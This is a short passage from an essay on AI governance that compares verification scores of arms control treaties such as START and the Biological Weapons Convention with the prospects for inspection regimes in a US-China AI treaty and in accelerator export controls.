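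The greatest difference may be political. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores more to the balance between the two sides, which had equal reason and ability to demand inspections, than to the danger of the weapons. They expect deep access to be harder to obtain for AI.

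A treaty between the United States and China might have some of that balance, but export checks do not, because the buyer accepts inspections without gaining any right to inspect the seller. The seller can refuse to ship more accelerators, but this gives it leverage only while the buyer can't get them elsewhere.
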